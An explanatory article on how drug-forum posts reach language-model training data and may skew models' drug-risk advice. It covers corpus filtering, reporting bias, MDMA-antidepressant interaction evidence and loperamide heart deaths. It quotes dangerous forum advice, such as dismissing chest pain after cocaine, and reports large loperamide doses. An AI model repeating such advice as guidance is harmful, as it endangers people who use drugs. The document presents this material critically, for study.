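# How pretraining on recreational drug forums shapes the risk advice language models give

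## Drug forums and how their text reaches a language model

A drug forum is a website, or a subreddit (a topic community on Reddit), where people who use drugs post questions, advice and accounts of what they took. The oldest have run since the 1990s, and drug forums together hold millions of posts. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from text that developers gather from across the web, which can include drug forums. People now ask these assistants questions they once asked on forums, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. Whether the errors and gaps in forum posts carry over into the assistants' answers depends on what the forums contain and what developers do with the text.

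### The sites and their checks

Bluelight, an international English-language forum, Hyperreal, its Polish-language counterpart, and subreddits such as r/opiates are open forums, where members' posts appear immediately. Any checking comes later, from volunteer moderators, who can delete posts, and from other members, who can reply. Bluelight says it "neither condemns nor condones" drug use and relies on frank discussion to bring out accurate information and get rid of the rest. By 2008 it had more than 80,000 members and a large team of moderators, according to Vice's *How 'Bluelight' Became a Life-Saving Encyclopedia of Drug Info*. This method works when somebody knowledgeable happens to read the thread and answers. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) point out in *HRIPBench*, a test of language models on drug safety questions, that volunteer-run forums leave gaps when someone needs guidance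 quickly.

Erowid, a Californian non-profit whose site dates from 1995, works more like a journal. Volunteers review the experience reports it collects, which are first-person accounts of taking a drug. The collection holds more than 38,000 reports on over 800 drugs, plants and fungi, according to *Trips and neurotransmitters* (Ballentine, Friedman and Bzdok, 2022). Under the procedure in Erowid's *Experience Report Reviewing* (2002), a report goes on the site when one trained reviewer approves it and becomes permanent when a second does, while two rejections delete it. By October 2002 the reviewers had read 10,719 submissions, published 4,527 and declined 6,072. The site has stayed selective, publishing about 35% of more than 100,000 submissions according to *Glowing Experience or Bad Trip?* (Mooseder, Malik and colleagues, 2022), which was written with two members of Erowid's staff.

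Reviewers reject reports that look invented, are unreadable, don't identify the drug, or only list what the writer did while intoxicated. They can't test the drug itself, and Ballentine and colleagues had to trust the writers' accounts of what they had taken. Erowid does not vouch for the accuracy of the site as a whole and tells readers to judge each page on its merits.

Two of Erowid's editorial rules could directly affect what a language model learns from its reports. Reviewers rewrite sentences that generalise from one person's experience, changing "gives you" to "gives me", for example, and remove lecturing advice to first-time users. They also store some reports without displaying them, in a category called the "cellar". Erowid's examples include a report that mentions hospitalisation without verifiable details or contact information. The rule is a sensible guard against hoaxes, but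 it also keeps some accounts of serious harm from being published.

TripSit, a volunteer group, and PsychonautWiki, a community-written encyclopedia, publish edited references. Editors can replace a mistake on these pages, whereas a correction on a forum appears somewhere below the original post. TripSit's best-known page is a chart that assigns a risk level, from "Low Risk" to "Dangerous", to pairs of recreational drugs, often with a short note on the reason. The chart is compact and easy to check line by line, but it has little information specific to a particular person's dose, health or prescriptions.

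### Why people ask there

Most of these sites describe their purpose as harm reduction, meaning advice and services that aim to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Doctors and drug services offer it too, but Wang and colleagues say stigma and criminalisation push people who use drugs online. In *Relational anonymity in reducing the harms of illicit drug use*, a Finnish interview study from 2024, a single parent explains that after one entry about drugs in a health record "that stigma follows you forever". The same parent had found it surprisingly easy to talk to a support worker under a pseudonym. *Stigma and Behavior Change Techniques in Substance Use Recovery*, a 2025 study of Reddit posts, describes people who hide their drug use from family and employers and open temporary "throwaway" accounts to ask about it. Posters also long wrote about "SWIM", short for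 "someone who isn't me", hoping to avoid incriminating themselves, though Erowid now refuses reports that use the term.

Forums also hold knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, especially about new substances that no clinical trial has covered. *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange*, a 2014 analysis of forum discussions, found that members ran something like an early warning system by posting about acute risks and side effects. Concern for safety ran through every theme, but the analysis also cites earlier work by Barratt and colleagues on discussions in which people sought out dangerous use and played down harm reduction. *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, a 2026 study of a Polish-language forum, describes such sites as part of a broader shift from professional to peer advice, with more emphasis on self-regulation and the benefits of drugs. Training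 data from forums would therefore include a good deal of careful safety advice, written largely by people who had already decided that drug use was worth it.

### One question through four stages

Wang and colleagues give "Is it safe to mix cocaine and cannabis?" as a sample question. How a model responds depends on how its developers have trained and equipped it.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averages this over a large number of tokens, and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the average. The calculation doesn't measure whether the text is true. Suppose a corpus, the collection of text used for training, held forty threads in which someone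 asked about cocaine and cannabis and a poster replied that it had been fine, and two clinic pages that warned about strain on the heart. The model would get better at producing both kinds of text, but in most contexts it would be more likely to produce the reassuring kind. The model is not yet an assistant at this stage, so if given only the question, it might answer, add three more questions, or invent a whole forum thread.

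In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the responses they prefer. The model then answers a question about drugs in an assistant's voice, and may give an explanation, a general warning or a refusal. Much of what it learned in pretraining is still in the weights, but post-training changes how readily the model produces it. Developers' choices can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues worry that safeguards built around disapproval of drug use may suppress information that would keep someone safe.

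Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A drug service could fine-tune a model on a few thousand questions and answers checked by pharmacists, including some about cocaine, to change its replies without repeating the expensive pretraining.

In retrieval, software searches chosen documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, without changing the model's weights. For their test, Wang and colleagues split harm reduction pages into 250-token pieces and searched them both by meaning and by exact wording, because a search by meaning alone can miss the name of a specific substance. They then merged the two rankings so that passages near the top of both came first. For a question about combining cocaine and cannabis, the useful passage is the entry where TripSit rates the combination "Caution" and explains that stimulants increase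 anxiety and the risk of distressing thought loops. A good answer then requires the search to find the entry, the entry to be correct, and the model to follow it over what it learned in pretraining.

### From forum page to training corpus

Bluelight can end up in a corpus without anyone selecting it, because most large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. A forum page that the crawler has copied stays in unless a later step removes it. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to copy their pages. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-led model whose web data excludes every site that barred Common Crawl's crawler or had no robots.txt file. Erowid's *Details about Providing an Email Address* forbids training AI on the site's reports without written approval. Such terms have legal force at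 most, since an automated crawler does not read them.

Developers usually apply blocklists of web addresses next, and many use a collection from the University of Toulouse that schools use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes it as a set of thematic lists that Fabrice Prigent updates two or three times a week. One of the lists is called *drogue*, French for "drug". *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) names the ten lists that the developers of the Falcon models chose from the collection. The drug list is not among the ten, which cover subjects such as pornography, phishing, dating, gambling and file hosting. About 99% of the blocked addresses are adult sites. The developers also scored addresses for suspicious words, but the examples they give are sexual.

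Later corpora were filtered in much the same way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large public corpus from the company Hugging Face, reports filtering by web address to reduce "NSFW [not safe for work] and toxic content". *FineWeb2* (2025) specifies that the blocklist was for adult content and credits the approach to RefinedWeb. Other developers used filters that could more easily have removed drug sites. Lucie's developers removed addresses tagged by the Toulouse lists from one of their two web sources, and did not name any categories they kept. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, says the Toulouse list was used to exclude adult, advertising, malware, phishing and fake-news sites, "etc." For the large English corpora, though, the stated targets have been sexual content and spam.

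Word-based filters treat drug pages less predictably. C4, a corpus that Google built in 2019, discarded any page containing a term from a list of obscene words. This filter would remove a thread about overdose for one listed swear word but keep a politely written page with worse advice. RefinedWeb's developers avoided this kind of filter partly because it had removed too much legal and medical text. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, describes classifiers that score individual sentences as hateful or NSFW and remove those above a threshold, so a crude drug thread could stay in the corpus with some sentences missing.

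*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute's successor to these corpora and shows how much now depends on quality scores. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, and filtering and deduplication left 9.7 billion. Their URL filter targets spam and adult content. A classifier then sorted each page into one of 24 topics. The full list, given in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), includes Health, Crime & Law and Social Life but has no category for drugs, so a thread on mixing drugs could fall under any of several topics. The same tool can also label a page as a discussion forum, which would have let Olmo 3's developers give forum pages less weight, but they did not use that label.

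Within each topic, they ranked pages by a quality score and repeated the best ones up to seven times in training. The score measures how closely a page resembles a set of example answers, some of which come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a subreddit where volunteers explain things in plain language. It does not measure accuracy. A fluent, friendly forum post about a drug may well score better than a terse warning, but this is a guess based on how the classifier works, and it would need to be tested on drug pages.

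Reddit text has often been added to training data separately from general web text. RefinedWeb excludes reddit.com, Wikipedia and the US government site that hosts medical research abstracts, to avoid overlap with hand-picked collections that others might add. Anyone training on RefinedWeb alone therefore lost two sources likely to correct forum advice. Dolma includes text drawn from 378 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023. It excludes posts marked "over 18" and everything from 26,123 banned or NSFW subreddits, including any subreddit with more than 10% of its posts tagged NSFW. Drug content is not itself a reason for exclusion, so whether a drug subreddit was included depends on whether Reddit banned it and how often its members used the NSFW tag.

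How Dolma's developers processed the posts they kept may matter more. They dropped comments with fewer than three votes or under 500 characters, and they stored each remaining comment as a separate document because small test models scored better that way than with whole threads. On an open forum, replies are the main safeguard against bad posts. These rules remove a short reply warning that the advice above it is dangerous, and they separate a long one from the advice it corrects. The rules also offer some protection, because they exclude posts that moderators had removed.

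Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate Reddit collection, but a later training stage of about 100 billion tokens includes text based on Reddit posts. Quiz questions that another model wrote from posts in "academically-relevant subreddits" make up 5.9% of that stage. The rewriting removes the poster's voice but would not by itself correct a poster's mistake, so a mistaken comment could become the answer marked correct.

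How much drug text survives filtering is uncertain. RefinedWeb's largest sources include blogging platforms, newspapers and scientific publishers, all far bigger than any drug site. If all 36,711 reports that Mooseder and colleagues analysed had entered Olmo 3's pretraining mix once, they would make up roughly one in 86,000 of its web documents. But such reports matter more for a question about an obscure stimulant, because a handful of them could be most of the training text on a substance with no clinical literature. The leading commercial developers keep their corpora private and describe them in general terms, so outsiders cannot make even this rough calculation for the assistants that most people use. Researchers can use open corpora to see what common filters do, but not to find out which ones OpenAI, Google or Anthropic applied.

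### Three ways forum text could skew advice

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without drug-forum text, which would be the direct way to measure the text's influence. Forum text could plausibly lead to faulty advice in three ways, but these are hypotheses, and studies of forums and studies of models can each test only parts of them.

The simplest hypothesis is that posts contain wrong statements and a model repeats them. Pretraining favours frequent claims, so a model is more likely to learn a myth that many posters share than one person's mistake. This hypothesis holds only if forum posts are fairly often wrong in the same direction, and if the model still learns the error despite the medical text elsewhere in the corpus. Academic documents, for example, make up 13.6% of Olmo 3's mix.

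A collection of forum posts can mislead even if every post is true, because some outcomes are more likely to be written about than others. This is called reporting bias, and filtering out false statements does not correct it. If a fraction *p* of the people who take a combination die, survivors write up a fraction *s* of their experiences, and friends or relatives write up a fraction *d* of the deaths, then deaths make up *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*s*) of all accounts. When nobody writes about the deaths, *d* is zero and no accounts describe a death, however dangerous the combination is. For example, if one user in a hundred dies and one survivor in twenty writes, a thousand users would leave about fifty accounts, all by survivors.

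Real collections are also skewed in other ways. Mooseder and colleagues call anonymous drug reports "likely a highly biased sample". Men wrote 79% of the Erowid reports they studied, and no opioid appears among the twelve most reported substances, although opioids cause a large share of overdose deaths. The bias may sometimes exaggerate risk rather than understate it, because people may be more inclined to write about a frightening night than a dull one, and forums that pass on warnings will over-represent some dangers.

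The remaining hypothesis is that models pick up the tone of forum posts. Forum users often tell each other what worked with great confidence, offering their own survival as evidence. A model that picked up this manner might reassure someone when a pharmacist would first ask about heart trouble or other medicines. Erowid removes some of this confidence by changing "you" to "me", while open forums leave it in. The hypothesis is especially hard to test on a finished assistant because tone is what post-training reshapes most deliberately. Post-training may have overwritten the forum manner, or it may have produced a confident and agreeable manner of its own, since people who rate answers tend to like being agreed with. A breezy reply about mixing two drugs could therefore come from forum text or from post-training.

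## Expert assessments of drug sites in 2001 and 2026

Language models can repeat false claims from drug sites, so it matters how often the sites are wrong and in what way. *Hallucinogens on the Internet*, a 2001 article in the American Journal of Psychiatry, warned that people could "bypass traditional channels of medical information" and learn online how to obtain and use drugs with unknown hazards. Two groups of researchers have asked experts to rate the information on drug sites. In 2001, the first group found dangerous advice on every site it checked. In 2026, the second group found posts that were fairly accurate but left out much of what a reader would need to stay safe.

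### Seven sites judged blind

In August 2001 the New England Journal of Medicine published a letter by Edward Boyer, Michael Shannon and Patricia Hibberd, doctors at Children's Hospital in Boston. They had surveyed seven "partisan" websites, their term for sites that spread information about illicit drugs, and experts had judged the material without knowing its source. Every site gave potentially harmful advice on managing a drug's adverse effects. According to Reuters' *Drug Web Sites Provide Harmful Information* (2001), one site recommended carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that can destroy the liver, as a cure for poisoning from psychedelic mushrooms. Such errors are especially dangerous because people look for this advice when they are already ill, and may follow it instead of calling for help.

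The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned their "harmful" labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two experts each called half of the recommendations harmful. They would agree on about half by chance, so a kappa of 0.81 would mean they agreed on about 90%. The finding therefore probably didn't depend on one unusually strict rater. But kappa doesn't measure whether the experts were right, since two doctors who had learned the same mistaken rule would still agree.

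More seriously, the letter gives no error rate. A site failed if it contained harmful advice, and a large site is almost bound to fail that test. If 2% of a site's recommendations were harmful and experts read 200 of them, the chance of finding no harmful ones would be less than 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). Erowid had about 13,000 pages by early 2002, according to *Just a Click Away* (Wax, 2002). The letter also doesn't report ratings for government sites, so readers can't tell whether official advice would have done better. It compares partisan and federal sites only by how easily people could find them. In five searches over ten months, partisan sites took eight or nine of the top ten results each time, and federal sites never took more than two.

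Boyer had a more mixed view of Erowid than the letter suggests. In Sherman's *Study* (2001), a news report on the letter, he said he first noticed Erowid because it described withdrawal from GHB, a sedative, about a year and a half before the medical literature described it well. Wax, a toxicologist, saw both the danger and the value of drug sites in two patients. A 14-year-old girl arrived at hospital hallucinating after taking a dose of cough medicine that she said a website had suggested. An 18-year-old man had a seizure after taking 2C-T-7, a new hallucinogen. A search of the medical literature back to 1966 found nothing about the drug, but Erowid and another site, Lycaeum, had extensive information.

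The same page could also contain both good and bad advice. Wax found that Erowid's GHB page warned that the drug could be extremely dangerous and should not be mixed with alcohol, but also explained how to make GHB. Another page compared taking belladonna, a poisonous plant, to "playing with dynamite" and then suggested a starting amount. Reviewers could have reached opposite opinions of these pages depending on whether they counted true statements or looked for dangerous ones.

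### Erowid's reply

*Web Sites with Misinformation about Illicit Drugs* (Erowid, 2001) objected to the letter on two points. Erowid also sent a reply to the New England Journal of Medicine, which declined to publish it for lack of space.

One objection concerned a survey of college students that Wax had worked on. Boyer and his co-authors reported that 27% of the students who had looked up drugs online said this made them more likely to use drugs. Erowid checked the survey and found that another 27% had said it made them less likely, which the letter left out. The complaint was fair, but the numbers are too small to support either side. Of the 94 students surveyed, 24% had looked up drugs online, so each 27% represents about six people.

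Erowid then overstated its own case. It wrote that, once 74 medical students were included, 9% of those who had looked up drugs became more likely to use them and 19% became less likely. But the breakdown it gives alongside these totals implies that about six students became more likely to use drugs and seven became less likely, and six out of roughly 32 is 19%, not 9%.

The medical disagreement was about taking antidepressants with or after MDMA (ecstasy). A comment on Erowid suggested that taking a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) after MDMA might reduce brain damage. SSRIs are the most familiar modern antidepressants and include fluoxetine, sertraline and citalopram. The letter warned that combining MDMA with SSRIs or with monoamine oxidase inhibitors (MAO inhibitors), an older class of antidepressant, had led to serotonin syndrome in some patients. In this condition, too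 much serotonin activity causes anything from tremor and agitation to rigid muscles, a very high temperature and death.

Erowid accepted that taking MDMA with MAO inhibitors was dangerous but argued that there was little evidence of the same danger with SSRIs. It cited a clinical study in which citalopram reduced the rise in heart rate and blood pressure that MDMA causes. It also cited experiments on rodents and dozens of unpublished user reports that described no serotonin syndrome.

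Those unpublished reports were weak evidence, because people who died could not have sent one in and people who became ill might not have recognised the syndrome. The clinical study was much better evidence, but its volunteers took citalopram before MDMA, whereas the comment on Erowid was about taking an SSRI afterwards. The idea that this would protect the brain came from animal studies. In 2007 Silins, Copeland and Dillon, in *Qualitative review of serotonin syndrome, ecstasy (MDMA)*, still considered it an open question whether SSRIs protected the brain in humans.

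### Later evidence on MDMA and antidepressants

SSRIs and MAO inhibitors both raise serotonin levels, but the difference in how they do it matters a great deal when someone takes MDMA. *The impact of antidepressant use on MDMA fatalities* (Rock, Rees and colleagues, 2026) describes how MDMA enters nerve cells through the serotonin transporter, a protein that normally carries serotonin back into the cell. Once inside, MDMA makes the transporter run in reverse, and serotonin flows out. SSRIs block the transporter, so less MDMA should get in. MAO inhibitors leave the transporter open and disable the enzyme that breaks serotonin down, so the serotonin that MDMA releases can build up to lethal levels.

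Reviews since 2001 have mostly supported this distinction. Silins and colleagues ranked drugs by their risk of causing serotonin syndrome when taken with ecstasy, rating SSRIs "less risk" and MAO inhibitors "high risk". They based the ranking on how well studies agreed and did not grade each study's quality. Malcolm and Thomas concluded in *Serotonin toxicity of serotonergic psychedelics* (2021) that true serotonin toxicity typically follows an overdose or a combination that includes an MAO inhibitor. In a plain-language summary, *Risks of Serotonin Syndrome when Combining Psychedelics with Antidepressants*, they describe the risk from MDMA with SSRIs as low "in a few small clinical trials".

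The trials offer only limited reassurance. Chacruna's *How Do Psychiatric Medications Interact with MDMA or Psilocybin?* summarises a systematic review of 26 randomised trials, nearly all on MDMA. The participants were young and healthy, and none took a psychiatric drug for longer than two weeks, whereas patients often take antidepressants for years. Some SSRIs, including fluoxetine and paroxetine, raise MDMA levels in the blood while blunting its effects. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* cites case studies in which life-threatening reactions seemed most pronounced with drugs of this kind, because they slow the breakdown of MDMA. The evidence points to a lower risk with SSRIs than with MAO inhibitors, but it doesn't show that the combination is safe for a particular person.

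Data from outside trials are harder to interpret. For *Reported Cases of Serotonin Syndrome in MDMA Users in FAERS Database*, Makunts, Jerome and colleagues (2022) searched 16 million adverse event reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2004 and 2021. MDMA appeared in 1,143 reports, of which 20 described serotonin syndrome. They counted SSRIs in six of the 20 and MAO inhibitors in four. All six SSRI reports also listed other substances.

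Makunts and colleagues emphasise that no case of serotonin syndrome involved MDMA alone, but only one of the 1,143 reports named MDMA as the sole drug. Serotonin syndrome appeared in under 2% of the MDMA reports, so one would not expect to find it in a single report. The six cases involving SSRIs and four involving MAO inhibitors do not show that the risks are similar, because far more people take SSRIs. Reporting to the FDA is mostly voluntary, and often nobody had confirmed that the drug was MDMA. MAPS Public Benefit Corporation, a company developing MDMA as a treatment, helped fund the study and employed some of the researchers.

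Also using the same FDA database, *Concomitant drugs associated with increased mortality for MDMA users* (Rock et al., 2021) found a higher risk of reported death with two SSRIs, citalopram and sertraline, and a lower risk with two others, fluoxetine and paroxetine. Of the study's 946 records, 944 listed at least one drug besides MDMA, so it is hard to isolate any one drug's role.

Rock and colleagues instead used British death records to compare 1,328 people who had died with MDMA in their bodies to 5,312 people of the same sex and similar age whose drug-related deaths did not involve MDMA. Post-mortem tests found antidepressants in 14.3% of the MDMA deaths and 25.1% of the others. After adjustment for other drugs and for whether the death was intentional, the odds of finding an antidepressant were about 40% lower in the MDMA deaths. Citalopram and sertraline were each less common in the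 MDMA deaths, the opposite of what the FDA reports had suggested.

Rock and colleagues propose using this result in harm reduction advice, as evidence that antidepressants may protect against MDMA, but the study is too limited to support that. Everyone in it had died, so it compares different kinds of drug death and cannot show whether people who use MDMA are safer with an SSRI than without one. Opioids, for example, were present in 77% of the comparison deaths and 37% of the MDMA deaths. The analysis adjusted for opioids but not for every other difference in the two groups' lives and health. Some people also stop taking their antidepressant before using MDMA, sometimes because they fear serotonin syndrome, so post-mortem tests would detect fewer antidepressants in the MDMA deaths. When the researchers looked at prescriptions instead, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically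 significant. MAO inhibitors were too rare to analyse separately, so the finding about antidepressants does not show that they are safe to combine with MDMA.

Later reviews support Erowid's position on serotonin syndrome more than the letter's. They rated the danger as low, although it was the subject of Boyer's main criticism of Erowid in the 2001 survey. Removing training data that conflicts with medical opinion at the time may therefore remove some claims that turn out to be right. But Erowid's suggestion that an SSRI might protect the brain went beyond the human evidence, and Erowid based its confidence partly on reports from people who had come to no harm.

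Some antidepressants are also much more dangerous than others to combine with MDMA. People have died after taking MDMA with moclobemide, a type of MAO inhibitor. Silins and colleagues cite an Australian study in which about one in 25 ecstasy users had deliberately combined the two. A forum post that said only "I take antidepressants and was fine" could be a true account from someone on sertraline, but following it could be disastrous for someone on moclobemide. A language model that learned from such posts might fail to distinguish between the two types of drug, although none of these studies tested models.

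### Twenty-five posts from Hyperreal

The 2026 assessment, *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, examined ordinary posts on Hyperreal, an open forum. In November 2023, Piotr Siuda and Paweł Matuszewski collected all 1,767,568 posts with the administrators' permission. They picked out health-related words by hand, used software to find words that appeared in similar contexts, and checked the expanded list. They used the list to find 159,145 posts, about 9% of the total, that discussed drugs in a medical context. The software sorted the medical vocabulary into 21 topics, such as antidepressants and antipsychotics, blood pressure, and hydration.

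The researchers found that drugs and health topics were linked on Hyperreal much as they are in medical literature. Ketamine was associated with depression, for example, and amphetamine with heart problems. They take this as a sign that the forum's knowledge is medically grounded. The method can't establish that, because it measures whether words occur in similar contexts, not whether the sentences are true. A user who claimed that amphetamine is harmless to the heart and a user who warned of a heart attack would both connect amphetamine with the heart.

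Four psychiatrists rated the quality of the posts. The researchers drew 100 posts at random for each topic, then chose 25 of the resulting 2,100 to cover a wide range of drugs and subjects. They judged existing questionnaires for rating health information unsuitable for forum posts, so they wrote one with 13 questions and revised it after the psychiatrists commented. Each answer scored from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", so a post could score between 13 and 65 points. The mean was 35.67, which Siuda and Matuszewski call average quality, although it is a little below the scale's midpoint of 39.

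The scores on individual questions are more revealing than the total:

| Question about the post | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Is it consistent with medical guidelines or evidence? | 3.55 |
| How good is it overall as a source of information? | 3.18 |
| Does it cover tolerance or interactions between substances? | 2.98 |
| Does it consider the risks of use? | 2.92 |
| Does it consider long-term effects? | 2.44 |
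| Does it present safety guidelines? | 2.33 |
| Does it consider individual differences in reactions? | 2.18 |
| Does it cover differences in dosage? | 1.99 |
| Does it encourage readers to consult a specialist? | 1.95 |

The posts were fairly accurate, but they often left out who might react differently and when to get help. One post that scored highly for accuracy correctly explained that taking oxycodone with other strong opioids greatly increases sedation, but the passage quoted in the study doesn't mention that the combination can also stop a person's breathing. Another writer warned readers that he or she was not a doctor or pharmacist, but didn't tell them to consult one.

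Omissions like these are harder to remove from training data than false statements, because a fact-checker could approve every sentence of the oxycodone passage. A model could reproduce the passage faithfully and still leave someone in danger. The Hyperreal ratings can't show whether models actually do this.

The ratings may also understate the quality of whole threads, because the psychiatrists rated individual posts, which Siuda and Matuszewski acknowledge came from broader discussions. A short reply about one side effect will score badly on long-term effects and dosage, even if other members cover both later in the thread. But a single post is the right unit for some training data, since corpora such as Dolma separate each Reddit comment from its thread.

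A purposive sample, which researchers choose deliberately for variety, can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are. Siuda and Matuszewski say they did not aim to represent the whole forum statistically. Their sample of 25 covers about one in 6,400 of the health-related posts and little more than one post per topic, so readers can't use the scores to compare advice on opioids with advice on stimulants or to calculate the share of Hyperreal posts that are dangerous.

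Even a random sample of 25 posts would have been too small to rule out rare but deadly advice. If 5% of posts contained a dangerous error, the chance of drawing 25 without one would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. Even if a random sample contained no such errors, the true rate could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation doesn't apply to a deliberately chosen sample. The accuracy score of 3.55 is also an average, so sound advice in most posts could mask potentially fatal advice in a few.

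Boyer and his co-authors looked for harmful advice about emergencies on seven websites, while the Polish psychiatrists scored individual posts on one forum for general quality. A site could do badly on the first test and reasonably well on the second at the same time, so the two assessments are not evidence that drug sites improved between 2001 and 2026.

### Whether forum members correct one another

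Defenders of open forums can reply that expert ratings of single posts leave out the replies, where other members object to bad ideas and readers can follow the whole argument. Tighe, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Information sought, information shared*, found many examples of this in 1,716 posts from three Australian forums where people discussed steroids and similar drugs. Members challenged each other's advice, tagged respected veterans to settle arguments, linked to research and sent people to doctors. They also often admitted that they didn't know something. Hyperreal, by contrast, scored low on recommending doctors, though the two studies used different methods and covered different drugs.

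Members didn't always base their arguments on evidence. In one thread, a member questioned advice that a relative beginner should add a new drug on only his second course of steroids. The member defending the idea cited his own five courses, and a third sided with the challenger, arguing "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The more cautious view had more support, but it still allowed for a higher dose of the original drug. Tighe and colleagues found that members gave great weight to personal experience and tended to dwell on the benefits. They also cite earlier research suggesting that steroid forums trust muscular members more, although a member's muscularity is a poor guide to how well he understands the risks.

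Replies can also reinforce a mistake. Assi, Keenan and Al Hamid (2022), in *Exploring e-psychonauts perspectives towards cocaine effects and toxicity*, studied 1,229 posts about cocaine from six sites, including Bluelight. They compared the themes they found with clinical reviews and judged the information credible. Yet one post they quote begins by agreeing with another member, then tells someone with chest pain not to panic, because "everyone's heart races", and recommends deeper breathing and a sedative. That advice could have been fatal. Heart attacks were among the main harms the study found in the threads, so the safe advice would have been to call an ambulance.

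None of these studies measured how often self-correction works. Doing so would require finding a large number of wrong posts and recording how many received a correct reply, how quickly it came and whether other members accepted it. Siuda and Matuszewski did not analyse how members interacted, and they call it an open question whether moderation or peer governance improves the information. The examples show that correction happens but sometimes fails, so a forum thread cannot be treated as checked. Correction is also likely to work least well for fatal mistakes, because the person who followed the advice cannot report what happened.

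## Loperamide and the deaths that forums did not record

For years, people in opioid withdrawal recommended loperamide, a cheap diarrhoea medicine sold as Imodium, to one another on drug forums. The FDA, the US drug regulator, did not warn until 2016 that large amounts could stop the heart. Many of the people recommending it had taken it and felt better, so their advice was probably sincere. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the deaths that followed were mentioned on forums. But only survivors could describe their own experience, so readers could have seen hundreds of truthful accounts and still badly underestimated the risk.

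### How a diarrhoea medicine became a withdrawal remedy

Loperamide is an opioid, like heroin and methadone, but at the labelled dose it acts on the gut and very little of it reaches the brain. Schifano and Chiappini (2018), in *Is there such a thing as a 'lope' dope?*, explain that the United States placed legal controls on it in 1977. Later studies found little risk of dependence, and by 1988 Americans could buy it without a prescription. Diarrhoea is a common symptom of opioid withdrawal, so people in withdrawal had a reason to take loperamide, and some then took far more than the labelled dose to relieve their other symptoms.

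*A Web-Based Study of Self-Treatment of Opioid Withdrawal Symptoms with Loperamide* (Daniulaityte, Carlson and colleagues, 2012) dated the first post on one forum to 2005 and found a substantial rise in posts between 2009 and 2011. Doctors usually date the forum advice later, from about 2008, as Bhandari, Siddique and colleagues (2024) do in the hospital case report *Loperamide-Induced Torsades de Pointes*.

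In *I just wanted to tell you that loperamide WILL WORK*, the same group (Daniulaityte, Carlson and colleagues, 2013) found more than 1,290 posts and coded a random sample of 258 for the reason for taking loperamide, the amount and the side effects. Posters mainly discussed it as a remedy for withdrawal and sometimes called it "poor man's methadone". Almost 70% discussed treating withdrawal and 25% discussed getting high, according to Sapra, Bhandari and colleagues (2019), in *A Rising Concern of Loperamide Abuse*. The typical amounts were many times the labelled maximum. The quotation in the 2013 study's title turns personal experience into a promise to somebody else, and a language model might pick up that confident tone from forums.

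Online advice reached at least some of the people who came to harm. *Loperamide Induced Torsades de Pointes* (Mukarram, Hindi and colleagues, 2016) describes a 26-year-old man who had taken loperamide for two months to treat diarrhoea during heroin withdrawal. He read on a blog that it could also produce a high, took much more, and survived a cardiac arrest in hospital. The patient in Palkar and Kothari's *Bradycardia and Syncope in a Patient Presenting With Loperamide Abuse* (2018) had also learned about the high online.

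Two patients are too few to show how much of the misuse the forums caused. Posts increased tenfold between 2010 and 2011, according to Medical Xpress (2016). But Sapra and colleagues note that the rise began in the autumn of 2010, just as tamper-resistant oxycodone tablets came onto the market. People who could no longer use their usual painkiller may have turned to loperamide and to the forums at the same time.

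### Heart deaths and the official response

In large amounts, loperamide blocks the potassium and sodium channels of heart cells. The cells then take longer to recover after each beat, which appears on an electrocardiogram as a long QT interval. The heart can then develop torsades de pointes, a fast, disordered rhythm that may end in cardiac arrest.

Most published cases came years after the first forum posts. *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022* (Patel, Rine and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that found 54 case reports of loperamide misuse from 1985 to 2016, 33 of them between 2014 and 2016. In May 2016 Medical Xpress reported on two patients who had died despite resuscitation and naloxone, the standard antidote to opioids. The FDA (2016) warned of fatal heart problems on 7 June, at least five years after discussion took off on the forum that Daniulaityte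 and colleagues studied. By then the agency had received 48 reports of serious heart problems with loperamide since 1976, according to HCPLive, a medical news site.

In January 2018 the FDA (2018) announced that it was still receiving reports of deaths despite the warning, and that it was working with manufacturers to put fewer doses in each package and wrap them individually. The FDA did not approve the new packaging until September 2019, according to Patel and colleagues, although articles often date the packaging limits to the 2018 announcement.

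Poison centres recorded about 0.005 cases of loperamide abuse per 100,000 Americans in 2010, 0.06 in 2016 and 0.01 in 2022. Patel and colleagues think the FDA's actions may have contributed to the fall, though other responses to the opioid crisis could also have helped. They cite a study in which online posts about loperamide misuse also peaked in 2016 and later declined.

### How many people died

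Bhandari and colleagues write that 1,204 reports to the FDA were "strongly associated" with loperamide abuse and that the adverse events led to 252 deaths. They credit a 2019 review, but Schifano and Chiappini published the figures a year earlier, using the FDA's public database. The database held 12,851 loperamide reports from 1977 to 2018. Of these, 1,204 mentioned abuse, misuse, diversion or a drug use disorder, and 252 of those recorded a death.

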